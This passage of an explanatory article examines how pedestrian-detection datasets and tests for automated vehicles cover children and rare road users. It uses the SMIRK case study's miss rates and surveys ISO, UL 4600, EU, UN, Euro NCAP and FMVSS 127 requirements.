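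Some of the requirements still depend on judgement. The data has to include "different levels of occlusion", with no specification of which levels or how many images of each. The tests count a person as occluded if their bounding box touches the edge of the picture, so they don't include people hidden behind objects such as parked cars. Automated checks test for "enough coverage" of positions in the image, and the developers support their claim of completeness with charts of distances and bounding box sizes. The requirements that SMIRK recognise pedestrians of any size and appearance exist because reviewers noticed they were missing during a formal review of the system requirements. People sitting or lying on the road are excluded.

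The balance requirement includes fairness with respect to age, again without a number. The boy makes up 12.5% of the pedestrians because he is one of eight figures. In the Swedish statistics the developers used for comparison, people under 20 were 23% of the population, 27% of the pedestrians in accidents and 12% of those killed. The developers chose to match the percentages for deaths, except that they included more women for fairness. Matching the percentages for all accidents would have required more than twice as many images of children, and all of them would have shown the same boy.

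The 12.5% also doesn't show how the developers divided the data. They trained the detector on three of the adults, used two others for internal tests, and kept the boy, a businesswoman and a construction worker for the final verification. The training data therefore contained no children, but children made up a third of the pedestrians in the verification data. This was a good way to test whether the detector could recognise a child after being trained only on adults.

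The developers tested the detector on the whole verification set and on eight slices: near, far, running, walking, occluded, male, female and child. The male slice contains only the construction worker and the female slice only the businesswoman. The last column shows the results with an extra check, which rejects objects that look too different from the training data so that the car doesn't brake for things like traffic cones.

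| Pedestrian | Images | Missed by the detector | Missed with the extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |

The detector's overall miss rate was only 2.1%, but 97% of its misses were images of the boy. In most of these, he was more than 80 metres away, beyond the range in the requirements. With the extra check, SMIRK missed 24% of the images of the boy beyond 80 metres and 0.6% of those within 80 metres.

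The developers blame the small number of pixels, and the geometry supports that explanation. The camera's focal length is about 900 pixels, so a 1.2 m tall boy would be 14 pixels high at 80 metres, while a 1.75 m tall adult would still be 16 pixels high at 100 metres. For this one boy, in front of open fields, his small size seems to have mattered more than his absence from the training data. But a simulated boy standing upright in ordinary clothes is an easy case.

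The developers also tested SMIRK in simulated drives. They varied six attributes, including the pedestrian figure, its direction and the car's speed, which gave 2,430 possible combinations. They report that 25 drives with a pedestrian cover every pair of values, but the six figures and five directions alone make 30 pairs, and 25 drives cannot cover them all because each drive includes only one. For example, the boy never walks straight towards the car in the published list. SMIRK braked in all 25 drives and avoided a collision in 23, including all four with the boy.

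The extra check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. The detector had found him, but the check rejected him, presumably because his work clothes looked unlike anything the three adults in the training data wore. Once the check rejects an object, it stays rejected in all later frames, so one such error could prevent the car from braking at all, although this didn't happen in the simulated drives.

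One of SMIRK's requirements limits the miss rate within 50 metres to 7%. The developers calculated a rate of 3.2% across all images within that distance and concluded that SMIRK met the requirement. But the published counts imply a miss rate of nearly 9% for the worker, and the rate was 22% for people at the edge of the picture. If the developers had also applied the limit to each slice, SMIRK would have failed on both of these slices.

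## What do safety standards and official tests require?

The main safety standards for automated driving don't specify how many different children a dataset must contain or what share of them a detector may miss, so developers have to choose these figures and defend them. SMIRK's developers, for example, set their own limit for missed pedestrians. Official tests do set limits, such as the highest speed at which a car must still stop for a child, but they use a child dummy of one size, normally in one set of clothes.

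### Hazards that nobody has listed

A car whose parts all work can still hit a child if its detector is bad at recognising children. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers this kind of hazard. Such hazards can come from an incomplete specification, as when engineers forget to list wheelchair users, or from a component that performs too poorly, as when a detector misses crouching children.

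Developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. If a test shows that the detector often misses crouching children, that scenario becomes a known hazard. A child on stilts may be an unknown one. Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups by fixing known hazards and searching for unknown ones. They then evaluate the remaining risk, recommend whether to release the system, and keep watching for problems in service. ISO covers these last three steps in separate clauses.

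Nobody can count the unknown hazards, so developers have to argue indirectly that few remain. A low missing mass could support this argument if the road-user types distinguish posture and mobility aids. But the standard sets no maximum for missing mass, and the developer chooses the criterion for acceptable risk. The 2022 edition is still current, and its revision, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was a working draft in July 2026.

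### What counts as a complete dataset?

ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) deals more directly with data. Hawkins (2025) lists its main requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Developers must look for dataset gaps that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and plan how to prevent or reduce them. If the detector meets its requirements in only some conditions, they must tell the engineers responsible for the wider system. For example, a team that knew its detector was bad at finding crouching children would have to tell those engineers, who could then add a sensor or lower the car's speed.

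In Hawkins's road sign example, the system has to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. This figure comes from an analysis of how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, not from ISO.

The data in the example must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. These are also the criteria in AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS.

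To be complete, the road-sign dataset needs images of every viable combination of six features. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 types of sign would take 74,304 images, but the dataset has about 52,000. The dataset could be complete only if many combinations were impossible or some types of sign were merged. Hawkins reports that the dataset had too few images with heavy rain and that the team added synthetic ones, but doesn't report how many combinations the dataset contained.

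The example also requires equal numbers of each type of sign. There were too few signs warning of particular wild animals, so the team merged them into one class. This may be harmless if a car should respond to all of them in the same way. But if a team merged wheelchair users into "pedestrians" for the same reason, its dataset would be balanced and the team couldn't tell that it had hardly any wheelchair users.

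The rules for the final test data are better suited to finding rare failures. People who didn't develop the model assemble this data, and they add images from the extremes of each range and combinations that human drivers find hard. For example, they might add an image of a partly hidden toddler in a dark coat at night.

"Complete" has a narrower meaning in the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, mostly that no values, records or labels are missing. The thousand frames of three children would be complete in this sense if every box had all its labels. The organisation using the data sets the targets for this measure and the others in the series.

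ISO/PAS 8800 is still in its first edition, from December 2024. A proposed follow-up, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), would have contained general requirements, but its status code in March 2026 marked the proposal as abandoned.

### Checklists and representative data

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, does more to help developers remember rare road users. Koopman, who described the child in the yellow raincoat, led the original drafting, and the third edition appeared in 2023. Developers write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and work through long lists of topics the case should address, including vulnerable groups such as children and people with mobility aids. If an item doesn't apply, they have to justify leaving it out.

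An independent assessor checks the safety case, but the standard sets no minimum score for detection or coverage. A developer could mention children in wheelchairs, describe the data collected and still have too few examples of these children in its dataset. The assessor would have to decide whether the developer's argument was good enough.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires datasets for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Developers must also consider the people on whom the system will be used and the places where it will operate. The article gives no numbers and doesn't list children or wheelchair users.

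Article 10 doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's existing vehicle legislation. The European Commission is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Its most recent amendment on automated driving, from March 2026, contains no requirements for training data, so any effect on the variety of children in datasets is still to come.

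### Approval in the EU

In the EU, a national authority has to approve a fully automated vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical rules. It lists wheelchair users among the road users that a system must detect, and it calls for special attention to children and prams in automated parking.

The rules set exact limits for movement. On urban and rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian at first, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. It must also avoid people who step into its lane if the time to collision is at least

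v / (2 × 6) + 0.25 seconds,

where v is the vehicle's speed in metres per second, 6 is its braking in metres per second squared, and the 0.25 allows for the brakes to respond. (Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers have a separate limit.)

At 60 km/h this gives 1.64 seconds, or 27 metres. The requirement applies only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, which means from about 39 metres away. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a child 1.0 m tall is 51 pixels high at 39 metres and 73 at 27 metres. A camera-based system therefore has to recognise children at these image sizes, although the rules don't mention pixels. The rules also don't specify the height of the pedestrian dummy for the track tests, so a vehicle could pass after being tested only with an adult dummy.

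The authority may assess a manufacturer's test results by "setting minimum coverage thresholds for various metrics". The rules don't specify these thresholds, and they address the coverage of tests, not of training images. The authority also spot-checks whether the safety argument is logical and the tests reasonably cover the chosen scenarios. Its assessors must be competent in ISO 21448, so this voluntary standard still influences approval.

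A footnote suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible limit for overall risk. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle meets this limit through test driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A vehicle could also meet the limit overall and still be more dangerous to children than a human driver. The manufacturer must therefore also show that the risk is no higher than with manual driving in each scenario relevant to safety. This requirement protects children better if "child runs out from behind a parked car" is its own scenario than if it is one example of "pedestrian crosses".

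The March amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), opens automated valet parking to mass production. Until then, manufacturers using the EU's small-series scheme could register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Tests of automated valet parking systems use a "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies and the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to.

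The laboratory places this object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. If a system can't detect anyone shorter than 1.0 m, the definition makes a 1.0 m child the smallest object in the test, which leaves out a 0.8 m toddler. The vehicle must still avoid all collisions with road users in its path, and the authority can demand extra tests. An authority that wants to protect toddlers should therefore check the chosen height before it looks at the results.

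### New rules at the UN

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two regulations on automated driving in June 2026, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). The first is a global technical regulation, which each country can choose whether to adopt into its own law. The second is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and it is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. However, the official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the second regulation, which fails only if more than a fifth of them object.

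Under the global regulation on autonomous vehicles, manufacturers will have to submit a safety case, have their safety management audited and monitor their vehicles in service. They must also describe the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself, including other road users. The draft set no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

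The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs recommends no particular method for making this comparison and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. Delegates were still discussing a revised version in September 2026. A careful driver would recognise a crouching child, so the comparison sets a high standard for detection, but it doesn't specify how many crouching children a test should include.

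The United States takes part in this work but has no national approval system for cars, so manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to Sidley, the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA requested comments on the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), partly to decide how it might relate to future American rules.

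None of these documents sets a number for the variety of people in a dataset.

| Document | What it requires | Rare road users | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Reduce known and unknown hazards | Developer lists them | Developer or its assessor |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Find and correct gaps that threaten safety | Developer lists them | Developer or its assessor |
| AMLAS | Argue that data is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Developer lists them | Reviewer of the safety case |
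| ISO/IEC 5259 | Measure data quality against chosen targets | User of the data lists them | User of the data |
| UL 4600 | Address every relevant item in a safety case | Includes children and mobility aids | Developer and independent assessor |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Use sufficiently representative data | Mentions groups of people in general | Nobody, for cars |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Test a reasonable range of scenarios | Wheelchair users, children, prams | National authority |
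| UN rules | Make a safety case for the ODD | Manufacturer describes them | Depends on the country |

### A seven-year-old in dark clothes

Physical tests leave less to the developer's discretion. The Euro NCAP programme has long tested whether cars brake for a child who runs out from behind parked cars. In the version used from 2023 to 2025, the child ran at 5 km/h and the car approached at 10 to 60 km/h. The child dummy represents a seven-year-old and is about 1.15 m tall, while the adult dummy is 1.80 m. Both normally wear a black top and blue trousers.

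Euro NCAP changed its tests in 2026, but its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* and *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) still refer to a 2018 ISO standard for the child dummy. Frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, so carmakers have a strong reason to do well in those tests.

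In June 2026 Euro NCAP approved a new child dummy (Larkin, 2026, *Euro NCAP approves full suite of AB Dynamics ADAS targets*). Its makers used radar and lidar measurements to adjust how strongly it reflects, and its legs move like those of a walking child. A successful test should therefore be better evidence about real seven-year-olds of the same build, but it provides no evidence about toddlers or children in wheelchairs.

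The American rule for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, uses a similar dummy. NHTSA issued the rule in 2024 with a compliance date of September 2029 for most new cars, and a carmakers' association challenged it in court the following January. Only one of the rule's six basic pedestrian scenarios includes a child, who runs at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars. A car travelling at any speed from 10 to 50 km/h must avoid touching the dummy.

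The child scenario takes place only in daylight, whereas some adult scenarios also take place in the dark. A car could therefore meet the rule without being tested with a child dummy at night, when the detectors that Li and colleagues tested did much worse. NHTSA also planned pedestrian braking tests for its consumer ratings but postponed them from 2026 to 2027 models. These tests also include a child running out from behind parked cars.

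The dummy's age group, posture and clothing are fixed, which leaves three of our scheme's six attributes to vary. Testing the dummy at every visible fraction, light level and pixel height would fill only 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 of the 3,600 cells, or 1%. Those tests would cover 66 of the 238 pairs of values (28%), but none with a crouching child or a wheelchair.

An experiment published in January 2025 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, suggests that clothing alone can affect whether a car slows down for a pedestrian. Researchers drove three 2023 models towards an adult dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark, and varied its clothes and the street lighting. A Subaru avoided the dummy in every run but one, while a Honda hit it in 84% of runs and a Mazda in 88%. Reflective strips like those on road workers' clothes made the Honda and the Mazda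 less likely to slow down.

Those strips make people easier for human drivers to see, so an engineer might reasonably assume they help a car too. The experiment covered only three models and no child dummies. But nursery schools often put children in reflective vests for outings, and a test with a dummy in dark clothes wouldn't reveal that a car brakes less reliably for children wearing them.

### Can carmakers tune their systems to the dummy?

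A carmaker can buy the official dummy, film it thousands of times and add the images to its detector's training data. The detector might then recognise the dummy almost perfectly without getting any better at recognising real children. A more realistic dummy can reduce this problem, but it will still represent only one child.

Euro NCAP has begun to vary its tests. CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing* quotes the programme's Michiel van Ratingen as saying, "We need to step away from those single point optimisations." Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes variations in speed, starting position, background clutter, obstruction and glare. In one, the adult dummy crosses at 8 km/h.

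These variations make it harder for a system that works only under ideal conditions to pass. But they mostly change the scene, so a detector tuned to the dummy could still recognise it among clutter. Changing the dummy's height, posture and clothes would address this problem more directly.

For example, a laboratory could prepare 100 combinations of height, posture and clothing and test each car on ten of them, chosen at random on the day. If a car would fail on ten of the 100, the laboratory would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one failure. The carmaker could still train on all 100, but its detector would then at least have to recognise a wider range of children. The main drawback is cost, since the laboratory would have to repeat each combination at several speeds.

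A few successful runs are also weak evidence of how often a car will fail. If a car avoids the child dummy once at each of nine speeds from 10 to 50 km/h, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 28%, even if the runs were independent random trials. They are not independent, because every run uses the same dummy.

Physical tests are still valuable because they test the whole car. The Cruise vehicle in the leaked documents recognised a child-sized dummy and then hit it, a collision that a perfect dataset would not have prevented. The same published speeds and pass mark also apply to every carmaker.

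A safety case can cover far more kinds of children than a laboratory can test, and a developer can adapt it to where the vehicle will operate. A shuttle outside a children's hospital needs more evidence about wheelchair users than a lorry that drives only on motorways, so requiring the same coverage score for both would be hard to justify.

The weakness of a safety case is that the developer chooses both the target and most of the evidence. If the developer never thought of crouching children, the safety case may omit them even if its argument is logical and well documented. A reviewer who makes only spot checks could easily miss the omission too.

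The EU rules let authorities check the argument with tests. As well as reading the documents, an authority must test some situations that are critical for perception, such as an object that is hard to detect. If a manufacturer's evidence about crouching children is all synthetic images, the authority could put a crouching child dummy on the track. The manufacturer would not have to know the dummy's size or clothes in advance.
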